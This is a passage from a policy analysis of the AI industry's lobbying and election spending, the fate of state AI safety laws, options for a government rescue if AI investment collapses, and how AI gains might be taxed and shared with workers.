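These places were not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when someone nearby is already angry, often about a specific project. Several of the questions were also only advisory. Even so, 40 of 41 is a remarkable record for ideas that the world's richest companies don't want to see spread. A Bowling Green State University poll in October also found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

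A ban in Piqua only sends the data center's developer to look for another town. The measures make construction slower and perhaps more expensive, but they don't change the taxes, safety rules and financial regulations that matter most to investors.

### What happened to the laws

Donors care about elections mainly because of the laws that follow, and the largest legislative fight has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption). In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many large AI companies and investors wanted some kind of national override. State attorneys general, child safety groups and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the measure by tying it to federal broadband money, and then negotiated a shorter pause with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee,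 who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn backed out, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

The defeat was narrower than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and many of the 99 senators who voted that way had probably been willing to support a deal a day earlier. The industry lost to a coalition that also had organized members, on a subject that had begun to attract attention. Leading the Future did not launch until the following month.

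Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on December 11, 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, helped shape the order. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the states' laws remained in force unless a court struck them down. In 2026, the White House proposed a framework under which Congress would bar states from writing their own AI rules. Brown and colleagues reported little movement in Washington toward passing it by June.

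Three large states went ahead with AI laws. The debate was longest in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating large changes. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI."

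| State | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety tests, outside audits and a way to shut models down (vetoed in 2024) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | Fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, incident reports within 72 hours, and no such ban |
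| Illinois | Not compared here | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |

The companies failed to prevent laws in California and New York, but the final laws were weaker than the versions legislators first passed. Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted the revised one. These outcomes are similar to what Peltzman's model predicts, in which a politician gives an industry much of what it wants but not all of it.

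That still doesn't meet the standard of proof for capture, because both governors had other reasons. Newsom objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were. Several Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto it, and he asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, and the federal administration's threats to sue states gave her another reason to be cautious.

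Illinois's governor signed an audit requirement for AI companies less than a month and a half after Leading the Future's campaign against Bores. Newsom had rejected such a requirement in 2024, and California's legislators had dropped it from SB 53. The Illinois law is therefore evidence against the view that money steadily weakens AI laws. Anthropic had supported it, so here too a wealthy company was on the side of regulation.

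### Influence that election results miss

A donor whose candidates lose most of their races can still get much of what it wants from the winners. Kalla and Broockman's experiment shows one way this can happen, which is that a legislator's staff may return a donor's call even if they don't owe the donor their jobs. This may be why the super PACs supported so many candidates who were bound to win. Crypto and AI groups spent only 18 percent of their money on safe seats and other contests with a near-certain winner, but these made up 61 percent of the contests they entered.

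Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer found good evidence in "Money in Exile" (2016) that companies donate to gain access to legislators. When a party loses many seats in Congress, some of its remaining members lose their places on powerful committees through no fault of their own. Companies regulated by those committees then cut their donations to these members. They would have had no reason to do so if they had donated because they liked the members' opinions.

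Sledge points out in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that allies in safe seats are more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them. This gives companies that want no federal safety law a large advantage. But preempting state laws also requires a federal law, which 41 senators can stop too. Since 2025, there has been little federal regulation of AI and no act of Congress overriding the states' laws. Money spent on access would produce roughly this result, but so would ordinary gridlock, so the result is weak evidence that the money had an effect.

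Fear can also change policy before anyone casts a vote. Bores warned that the campaign against him would discourage other legislators, and Larsen said he had joined the race because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Suppose 100 state legislators are considering AI bills, and ten of them drop theirs after seeing what happened in New York. Leading the Future's $8.1 million would have stopped ten bills at $810,000 each. This effect would not show up in election results, and the ten legislators would have little reason to mention it. Most of them could not count on $15 million from a rival network, so they would have reason to fear a similar campaign even if Bores had won narrowly.

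But deterrence depends on reputation, and the November elections damaged that reputation. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear, and that Brown's return gave them much less to fear. Sledge saw general election candidates compete to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Frightened politicians would not do that. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Researchers could check for deterrence by comparing how many AI bills legislators in safe and competitive seats introduced before and after the New York primary. If the money frightened legislators, the number should have dropped more among those in competitive seats.

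Election results reveal least about changes to a bill's wording. New York's maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90 percent between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fell from 2 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent for the smallest of them, and is now negligible for the largest. The law kept its name, its sponsors celebrated it, and Bores ran for Congress on it, so a voter would have had to read both versions to know what had been cut.

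## What governments would do if AI investment collapsed

A crash in AI investment looked more likely in autumn 2026 than it had a year earlier. Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, points to several warning signs. In September, Oracle delayed a payment on a data center's debt. In October, OpenAI sharply cut its revenue forecasts, and investors rushed to buy protection against defaults.

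### Who each view expects governments to rescue

The five views lead to different predictions about who would get help and what they would give up for it.

| View | Who would get help | Likely terms |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Companies and lenders with the most at stake and the best lobbyists | Cheap loans or guarantees with few conditions, and shareholders keep their stakes |
| Elite networks | Firms whose executives officials already know and trust | Terms that officials settle quickly and privately with those executives |
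| Dependence on business | Firms whose failure, or refusal to lend, would do the most damage | Generous for firms that could refuse the offer, harsh for firms that could not |
| The leverage of the state | Companies that are useful to the president | Help in exchange for shares, pledges or loyalty |
| Rivalry and voters | Bank depositors, insurance customers and workers | Shareholders lose their money, and any help for AI companies stays small or hard to see |

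A rescue of large lenders would fit most of these views, so it would do little to show which is right. How the government treated shareholders would be better evidence. If they kept valuable stakes in a company that public money had saved, capture would look more likely, because voters and rivals would probably insist that shareholders lose everything. Elite networks would be the best explanation if two similar lenders got different treatment and only the favored one had friends at the Treasury.

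### Losses in the invented deal

Suppose the developer in the invented deal pays only 40 percent of its $40 billion rent, or $16 billion, and then fails. Its stock and the chips become worthless, and nobody wants the building. Ignoring interest and running costs, the losses are divided as follows.

| Who | Put in | Got back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $24 billion loan | $16 billion from rent and $5 billion from the chipmaker's guarantee | $3 billion |
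| Data center owner | $6 billion of its own money | Nothing | $6 billion |
| Chipmaker | $10 billion for shares and $5 billion to honor the guarantee | Nothing | $15 billion |

The losses total $24 billion, because the project cost $30 billion and only $6 billion of the rent came from outside the deal. The chipmaker had supplied the other $10 billion. It also earned a profit on the $20 billion of chips it sold. If the chips cost $5 billion to make, that profit was $15 billion, which exactly offsets its losses.

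Lenders may most need a government rescue, even though they lose the least. Shareholders can lose large sums without endangering anyone else. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Situational Awareness, once worth $45 billion, lost 67 percent in July 2026 and sold nearly all its shares to the trading firm Citadel Securities. The sale went through without a government rescue.

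Lenders often owe most of their money to someone else. Suppose a life insurer owes its customers $10 billion and has $10.8 billion of assets, a fifth of them in loans like the one in the deal. The lenders in the deal lost an eighth of their loan, so this insurer would lose $270 million, about a third of its $800 million cushion. If the chipmaker also failed and could not honor its guarantee, the loss would rise to a third of the loan. The insurer would then lose $720 million and be close to failure.

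The lenders therefore have a strong interest in keeping Nvidia in business. Its guarantees total at most $118 billion, roughly equal to its revenue in one good quarter of 2026. But in a crash, its revenue would fall just as the guarantees came due.

Government help for an AI company can also end up with the lenders who financed the data center it rents. If the government gave the failed developer $3 billion for rent, the developer would pay the data center's owner, who would pay the lenders. The lenders would recover their whole loan, while the developer's shares would stay worthless and the owner and the chipmaker would lose as much as they would have without the help. Money reported as saving an AI company could therefore go to the insurers and private credit funds that made the loan.

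### Four forms of rescue

A government has several ways to help, and each goes through different officials.

| Form | Who receives the help | Who decides | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for an AI company | A developer, chipmaker or data center owner | Congress, unless an agency can use an existing program | General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–09 |
| Loans to markets | Any firm that meets a general test | The Federal Reserve, with the Treasury secretary's approval | Corporate bond purchases, 2020 |
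| Protection of insurance customers | Customers of a failed insurer | State regulators, courts and guaranty associations | Executive Life, 1991 |
| Public contracts and tax credits | Companies that sell to the government or keep building | Agencies for contracts, Congress for most tax credits | Tax credits for chip factories, since 2022 |

A government can rescue a company through bankruptcy, as happened with General Motors and Chrysler. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, puts the total support for the two carmakers at $80 billion. The government lent them money to keep operating during the court restructuring of their debts, which took weeks. The factories stayed open, but General Motors' old shareholders lost nearly everything. A government could treat an AI developer the same way, keeping its models running under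 new owners.

A public contract is the easiest form of support to disguise. In the hypothetical deal, an agency could take over the lease and pay the remaining $24 billion of rent, and officials could describe this as buying computing power for research. Comparing the rent with what other landlords charge is one way to detect a subsidy. Similar computing might cost half as much after a crash, in which case $12 billion of the rent would be a subsidy.

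### What the Federal Reserve could do

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, lets the Fed lend beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances." Raskin, a former Fed governor, traces its rationale to Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who thought a central bank should lend in a panic to otherwise sound firms that could offer good collateral. The Fed used the power in 2008 to lend to the insurer AIG and to help JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns.

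Those loans were unpopular, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the power:

- The Fed must lend through a program open to a broad group of borrowers. Under a rule the Fed adopted in 2015, at least five firms must be eligible.
- It may not set up a program to help a single company avoid bankruptcy.
- It may not lend to insolvent borrowers, which include firms in bankruptcy and firms that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts in the previous 90 days.
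- It must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Treasury secretary must approve each program, and the Fed must report to Congress within seven days of authorizing a loan.

The developer in the hypothetical deal could not borrow under these rules once it had stopped paying rent. The insurers and credit funds that lent to the data center could probably borrow if the Fed opened a program for lenders in general. The loans would give them cash but would not reverse their $3 billion loss.

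The protection offered by the collateral rule depends on how the Fed values the collateral. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed lent banks the full face value of bonds that had lost part of their market value. Those bonds were mainly government debt or had government backing, so they would almost certainly repay in full at maturity. A loan to an empty data center offers no such assurance. If the Fed accepted the $24 billion loan at face value, it would lend $24 billion against a claim worth $21 billion.

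A program open to everyone can still help particular companies a great deal. In March 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and it later capped the purchases at $750 billion. It bought only about $14 billion, including some of Apple's bonds, because the announcement alone brought private investors back. Boeing, which had asked for federal aid for itself and its suppliers, raised $25 billion from bond investors that spring and no longer needed the aid. A similar program in an AI crash would make borrowing easier for hyperscalers, even if it didn't name any of them. It would do less for OpenAI or Anthropic unless the Fed also accepted borrowers without high credit ratings.

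Raskin fears that President Trump would use these powers to reward his allies and punish his enemies. She thinks his administration would probably bypass Congress and that the Supreme Court would be unlikely to stop it. She has some legal grounds for concern, since few people could show in court that a loan to someone else had harmed them. But under Dodd-Frank, the Treasury secretary can block an emergency program but cannot order one, and starting one normally takes the votes of at least five of the Fed's seven governors. A president would have to win their cooperation or replace enough of them.

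The Treasury also controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to steady the dollar. The Treasury used it to guarantee money market funds in 2008 and to support Argentina with a $20 billion currency swap in October 2025. The fund is small compared with the more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt, but the Treasury can use it quickly without a vote in Congress.

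### Insurance customers and the guaranty funds

Dayen argues that the insurance system already has a way to rescue AI's private lenders. Private equity firms own life insurers with at least $1.5 trillion in assets, and they have put much of the policyholders' money into private credit. Dayen writes that if an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay all its liabilities, so the public bears the loss instead of the private equity firm.

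Every state requires licensed life insurers to join a guaranty association. When a court orders an insurer liquidated, the associations use its remaining assets to keep policies going or pay claims, and surviving insurers make up the shortfall on covered claims. Most states limit protection to about $300,000 for a death benefit and $250,000 for an annuity. The associations don't protect the insurer's owners, whose shares become worthless.

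Suppose a customer has a $600,000 annuity in a state with a $250,000 limit, and the failed insurer's assets cover 90 percent of what it owes. The association guarantees her the first $250,000. She gets 90 percent of the other $350,000, or $315,000, and loses $35,000.

Taxpayers often pay part of the cost, which supports Dayen's broader point. Many states let surviving insurers deduct their contributions from state taxes, commonly over five years. If insurers can deduct the full amount over that period, a $1 billion contribution costs the state $200 million a year, and the insurers lose only the use of the money until they recover it. In states without the deduction, insurers and their customers pay more of the cost.

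Customers whose policies fall within the guarantee limits have little reason to check whether their insurer is lending to data centers. A private equity owner can collect fees and profits in good years and lose no more than its stake if the insurer fails. But it could make the same bet with any risky investment, so this incentive problem is not specific to AI.

Past insurer failures have hurt customers and have not been windfalls for the owners. California seized Executive Life in 1991, after it had bought large amounts of junk bonds, and some customers with large policies never received everything they were promised. Connecticut took control of PHL Variable, a private equity-backed insurer, in 2024 and temporarily limited its life insurance payouts to $300,000.

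The guaranty system therefore rescues many customers of a failed insurer, but not the insurer's owners, the data center or the developer. It could still lead to a larger rescue if several big insurers failed together. Most states cap what guaranty associations can collect from surviving insurers at about 2 percent of premiums a year, so the associations might need many years to raise the money. Retirees waiting for their annuity payments would put more pressure on Congress than any AI company could.

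### The backstop remark and what followed

The public argument over a rescue began on November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). A backstop would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI or its partners could not pay, so lenders would charge less interest. Friar said soon afterward that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments.

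David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centers, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. He said that OpenAI's discussions about loan guarantees had been about American chip factories.

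OpenAI had already asked the White House for a different kind of help. Its October 27 letter proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical grid equipment. If the credit applied to the full $30 billion cost of the hypothetical data center, it would be worth $10.5 billion, well over the $6 billion the owner put in.

Unlike a backstop, a tax credit goes to companies whether or not their projects fail, so Altman's denial did not contradict the request. But both would shift some of the projects' cost to taxpayers, and the credit would cost money even if AI succeeded. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration about its plans.

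Within weeks, Sacks made an argument that officials could later use to justify a rescue. Open Markets Institute quotes him as saying that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards." He did not retract his promise, and he may only have been defending the administration's policies. But officials who believe that a reversal would cause a recession will find it hard to do nothing once the reversal begins.

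Officials did not endorse a rescue in 2026. On October 21, as technology shares fell, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that AI posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). If he were right, an emergency rescue would have little justification.

Some people in business expect the government to take on the risk anyway. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, argued in September that AI developers face more liability than public markets can carry, and that their only option is to ask the government to nationalize them. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) extends this argument to the private credit that pays for data centers.

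Policy can move a long way without anyone formally breaking a promise, as officials' statements on liability show. In September, Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). On November 12, the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The two statements cover different kinds of liability, and the White House presented its request as an update to old rules, but the limits could save AI companies money after an attack by their models.

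### Whether a rescue has already begun

Some critics think the rescue is already under way. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts government investments in AI companies, tax credits, federal purchases of AI and help with foreign sales as part of it. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company money or guarantees, and covert ones, which help it through lighter regulation, tax relief or protection from competition.

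Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. The bill would make it easier to get permits for data centers and energy projects. According to Raskin and her co-author Kristina Karlsson, it would also require data center companies to pay for the grid power they use. Raskin and Karlsson oppose the bill, partly because it would encourage companies to build their own gas plants.

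A policy looks more like a bailout if it helps failing companies more than healthy ones. This bill hardly fits that description, because faster permits do little for a company that has run out of money to build, and they also help renewable energy and transmission projects. By the same standard, most permits and tax credits are subsidies for a boom, though they may still be bad policy.

A more worrying example from Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer is the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in August to exempt certain data center bonds from some of the rules for packaging debt and selling it to investors. The exemption can spread AI debt to more pension funds and insurers, although it does not itself rescue anyone. In a crash, a wider group of lenders would then have reason to ask for help, and more voters would have savings at risk.

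*AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026) uses the word "bailout" for an intervention that involved no loan. In November, Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of market value while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was absent for eleven days. Trump said he had "convinced" the company to bring Huang back, and Vighi writes that its shares then rose 31 percent in a day. This would show how much a president can do for shareholders without spending public money, though part of the rise may have reflected relief that an experienced executive had returned.

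### The case for refusing in advance

In a report for Open Markets, Scherer answers the arguments AI companies would probably make for a rescue. He groups them into claims that a company is too important to fail and claims that it deserves help.

Scherer's best argument is that AI companies are not banks. When a bank goes into ordinary bankruptcy, its customers may be unable to pay their bills, but a developer or cloud company can keep operating while a court reduces its debts. If the danger is that one company's failure will cause others, Scherer argues, the government can prevent that without rescuing the first company. Banks and insurers with enough capital could absorb their losses on a bankrupt data center.

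Jobs are also a weaker reason for a rescue than they were for the carmakers. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, according to the Open Markets Institute, while General Motors employed 242,000 in 2008. Construction workers would lose jobs too, but the government could help them directly without protecting the owners of data centers.

Governments might also have to rescue AI companies more than once, because AI chips lose most of their value within a few years and a rescued company would soon need to buy new ones. By contrast, railroad tracks and fiber-optic cables last for decades, so later owners could still use them after earlier investment booms collapsed.

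Scherer also claims that generative AI breaks down on even moderately complex tasks and that leading the world in it has little value. The first claim was plainly wrong by the end of 2026, which makes the second much harder to defend. The argument for bankruptcy depends on neither, because a useful model can stay in use after its developer's shareholders have lost everything. Chapter 11, the US process for reorganizing a bankrupt company, exists partly to save businesses that are worth more if they keep operating than if they are liquidated.

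Scherer admits that politicians might sympathize more with AI companies if a war or some other shock caused the crash, because the companies could then claim to be innocent victims. But he argues that such a shock would only expose weaknesses the companies had created by borrowing so much.

In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to commit, before any collapse, to rejecting public money for the industry under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) add a political reason in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*. They think President Obama's administration suffered because voters believed it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else.

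Casar (2026) turned the idea into a House resolution, which he introduced with Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats on October 29. They oppose using emergency Fed loans, Treasury money, share purchases or debt guarantees to rescue insolvent AI companies. They want the companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks to give back their gains, including any yachts and "survival bunkers."

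The resolution also covers financial firms "with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector," and its effect would depend on how officials read those words. Nearly every large bank has some exposure, so a broad reading would rule out much of the emergency lending that a crash might require. If the text covered only insolvent firms, it would add little to Dodd-Frank's existing limits on Fed loans.

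Dayen (2026) notes in *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* that the resolution is nonbinding. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January, though Democrats will then control the House. In *‘Let Them Fail’*, Manríquez (2026) expects Waters to chair the committee that oversees banks, where she could turn the idea into a bill. A binding law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

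### The case for keeping emergency powers

Defenders of emergency lending reply that a panic can ruin sound firms along with reckless ones. Suppose a private credit fund owes its bank $6 billion and owns loans that will repay $10 billion if the fund holds on to them. The bank demands its money during a panic, when buyers will pay only 55 cents on the dollar for the loans. The fund raises $5.5 billion and fails, its investors lose everything, and the bank loses $500 million. A $6 billion loan from the Fed at a high interest rate would have prevented these losses, and the Fed would have got its money back.

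Officials would find it hard to tell at the time whether the loans were sound. In the hypothetical deal, lenders would probably insist that the data center had only a temporary shortage of customers, and officials would have a few days to decide whether to believe them.

Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the American response in 2008, argued in *Firefighting* (2019) that Congress had gone too far in limiting emergency powers. They worried that officials would have to wait for Congress while a panic spread. They were defending their own decisions, but they had more experience of a modern panic than almost anyone else.

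The 2023 bank failures provide evidence for both sides. Regulators guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. A report by Open Markets Institute calls this a rescue of rich depositors whose losses would not have spread, but it also describes how the bank's collapse started a run on First Republic, which failed seven weeks later. The danger to other banks was therefore real, though it may not have justified protecting every depositor.

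A ban could also fail because Congress can repeal its own laws. In 2008, it passed a $700 billion rescue four days after the House first voted it down. A ban would still force legislators to hold a public vote before helping AI companies, which could prevent a quiet rescue for insiders but could also delay a necessary one.

Financial authorities such as the Fed consider the banks sound. The largest banks have nearly $1 trillion of AI-related exposure. Losing an eighth of it, the share the lenders lost in the invented deal, would cost them about $125 billion, and losing a third would cost about $330 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks could absorb more than $550 billion of losses in a severe recession and still have more capital than the rules required.

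Many of the borrowers are profitable cloud companies and utilities, so losses of a third are unlikely. But an AI crash could cause a recession, and the banks would then lose money on credit cards and property loans as well as on AI. The stress test also cannot show how much the banks would lose through private credit funds if supervisors lack some of the data, as Fed officials said in December.

Private credit may be in more danger than the banks, but it would probably fail more slowly. Many funds can limit how much their investors withdraw, and insurance customers often pay a penalty for leaving early. In the Federal Reserve's spring survey, financial professionals were already worried that withdrawals could make these funds lend less and tighten credit elsewhere. A slower failure would give officials time to examine the loans and let a court handle the bankruptcies, but it would also give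 lenders and developers months to lobby for help.

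## Who would share the gains if AI succeeds

If the investment in AI pays off, the main dispute will be over who gets the profits rather than who bears the losses. Most people live on wages, and a successful AI industry could shift more of the country's income to company owners. Those owners include the venture funds, founders and trading firms that would have wanted help in a crash, and they would have as much reason to resist sharing the profits.

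### How income could move from wages to owners

AI can reduce workers' share of income by replacing them, as when a company swaps its call center staff for an AI service. It can also hold down the pay of people who keep their jobs, because an employer who could buy a similar service for $20,000 a year has little reason to raise a $60,000 salary. An AI boom can lower workers' share even if it doesn't affect anyone's job. If a chip design company with relatively few employees sells an extra $100 billion of chips, it adds far more to profits than to wages.

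AI might instead narrow the gap between workers. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026) describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI's help, they finished 40 percent faster and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. But the experiment did not measure pay, and whether such workers would earn more depends on how easily they could move to another employer and remain as productive.

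The shift from wages to profits matters because a small share of households owns most of the wealth. According to Barr, the bottom 50 percent of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the top 10 percent hold 59 percent and the top 0.1 percent hold 15 percent.

### What the data show so far

The labor share is the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the series peaked in 1960. Most of the decline came after 2000, the comparison year used in *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). A broader measure fell below half in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent (2026) reports, in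 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of US income.

| Quarter | Workers' share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 1960 | 66.2% | Output of nonfarm businesses | Phillips |
| First, 2000 | 63.9% | Same | Crosby |
| First, 2026 | 53.7% | Same | Phillips |
| Second, 2026 | 52.8% | Same | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
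| Third, 2026 | 49.6% | All US income | Main Street Independent |

The last row uses a broader measure than the business series, so it does not show that workers' share of income fell by three points in three months. The business series includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The broader measure counts only employees' pay and compares it with all income, including rent.

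AI probably explains little of the long decline in workers' share of income. The share had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. GDN Online attributes the fall to forces such as weaker unions and globalization. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks even the recent productivity gains came before AI had much effect. Barr said in July that there was little evidence of job losses from AI across the economy, though some young workers were finding it harder to get a first job.

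AI may have contributed more to the latest drop in labor's share of income. Over the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1 percent. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in that quarter, compared with $74.4 billion in the previous one. Chip sales could account for some of the increase, but the totals do not separate AI companies from other companies, and profits often vary widely from quarter to quarter.

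### Why a tax system built on wages would raise less

Payroll taxes and the individual income tax supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and the corporate income tax supplies about a tenth. Most of the individual income tax comes from pay, though some falls on investment income.

An unmarried worker who earns $60,000 costs her employer $64,600, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. The government collects about $9,200 in payroll taxes and $5,000 in income tax. If her employer replaces her with an AI service at a third of the cost, or about $21,500, its profit rises by $43,100, and the government collects 21 percent of that in corporate tax, about $9,050. If the developer and its suppliers make $5,000 of profit on the service, they owe another $1,050. The government would then collect $10,100 instead of $14,200, nearly 30 percent less. Taxes on dividends would narrow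 the gap, but Social Security and Medicare, which rely on payroll taxes, would lose the full $9,200.

If she finds another job at the same pay, the government still collects $14,200 from her, plus $10,100 from the companies. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that takes money from technology companies, relies on this argument in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026). It expects displaced workers to find other work and thinks the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically for many years.

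Total wages can also rise while labor's share of income falls. If the economy doubled in size while the labor share dropped from 53 to 40 percent, total wages would still grow by about half. Tax revenue would rise too, though more slowly than the economy. Revenue would shrink only if total pay fell, which would take far more automation than is evident in the data.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that AI could reduce demand for human labor so much that governments would have to shift the main burden of taxation away from labor. Falling wages would shrink the tax base just as more people needed help.

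### Taxes, payments and public ownership

Governments could tax the gains from AI, hand out money, or own part of the companies through a public wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds company shares). Such a fund can both raise money and spend it.

| Response | Where the money comes from | If AI profits doubled | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on unusually high profits | AI companies and other firms that earn them | Revenue would more than double | Telling luck or market power from a reward for risk |
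| Tax on AI use | Customers and developers | Revenue would follow sales, not profits | It discourages useful purchases |
| Cash payments | Whatever Congress provides | No change unless Congress raised them | They need a source of funds |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends and share sales | The fund would roughly double | The state owns companies it regulates |

The tax that Korinek and Lockwood favor depends on a distinction between two parts of profit. The normal return is what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Anything above that is economic rent, which the investor would have gone ahead without. Suppose investors need an annual return of 8 percent, or $800 million, to build a $10 billion data center. One project would earn $2 billion a year and another $1 billion. A 50 percent tax on all profit leaves the second project with $500 million, so nobody builds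 it. A 50 percent tax on rent takes $600 million from the first and $100 million from the second, so investors build both.

Risk makes rents hard to identify. A venture fund may invest equally in ten developers, lose everything on nine and get back ten times its money on the last. The fund has only broken even, although the winning investment looks like pure rent when viewed alone. Norway has come close to solving this problem for oil. It takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits but lets them deduct their investments, including unsuccessful ones, and they have kept drilling. This approach may be harder to apply to AI companies, because they could shift some of their profits to another country, whereas oil has to be extracted where it is found.

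Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a simpler tax in May 2025. Each time a customer paid to use a model, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue would go to the government for redistribution. If AI brought in the $2 trillion of new annual revenue that Bain & Company thinks the industry needs by 2030, this "token tax" would raise $60 billion a year, or about $460 per household. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) objects that governments should tax the gains from AI, not its use. Korinek and Lockwood would partly agree, because they want governments to distinguish AI that people buy for themselves from AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services. A tax on a business's AI costs passes into the price of its products, which may then be subject to sales tax as well.

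OpenAI has suggested considering higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to ITIF. OpenAI's own investors would pay those taxes. The tax break for venture fund managers has survived opposition from three presidents, which suggests that such a proposal would face strong resistance even if OpenAI is sincere.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* argues that consumption taxes become more important as wages shrink, but may eventually raise too little revenue as well. If autonomous AI systems produced most goods and used many of them to expand further, humans would consume only a small part of the total. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because taking less now leaves more to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how patient people are.

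Cash payments are the simplest way to help people who lose their wages, but sending every household $1,000 a month would cost $1.56 trillion a year, about 30% of what the federal government collected in 2025. The best American evidence on how people respond comes from a study that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that 1,000 low-income people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Jobs were available to the participants, so the study is weak evidence of how people would respond to payments in a country where work is scarce.

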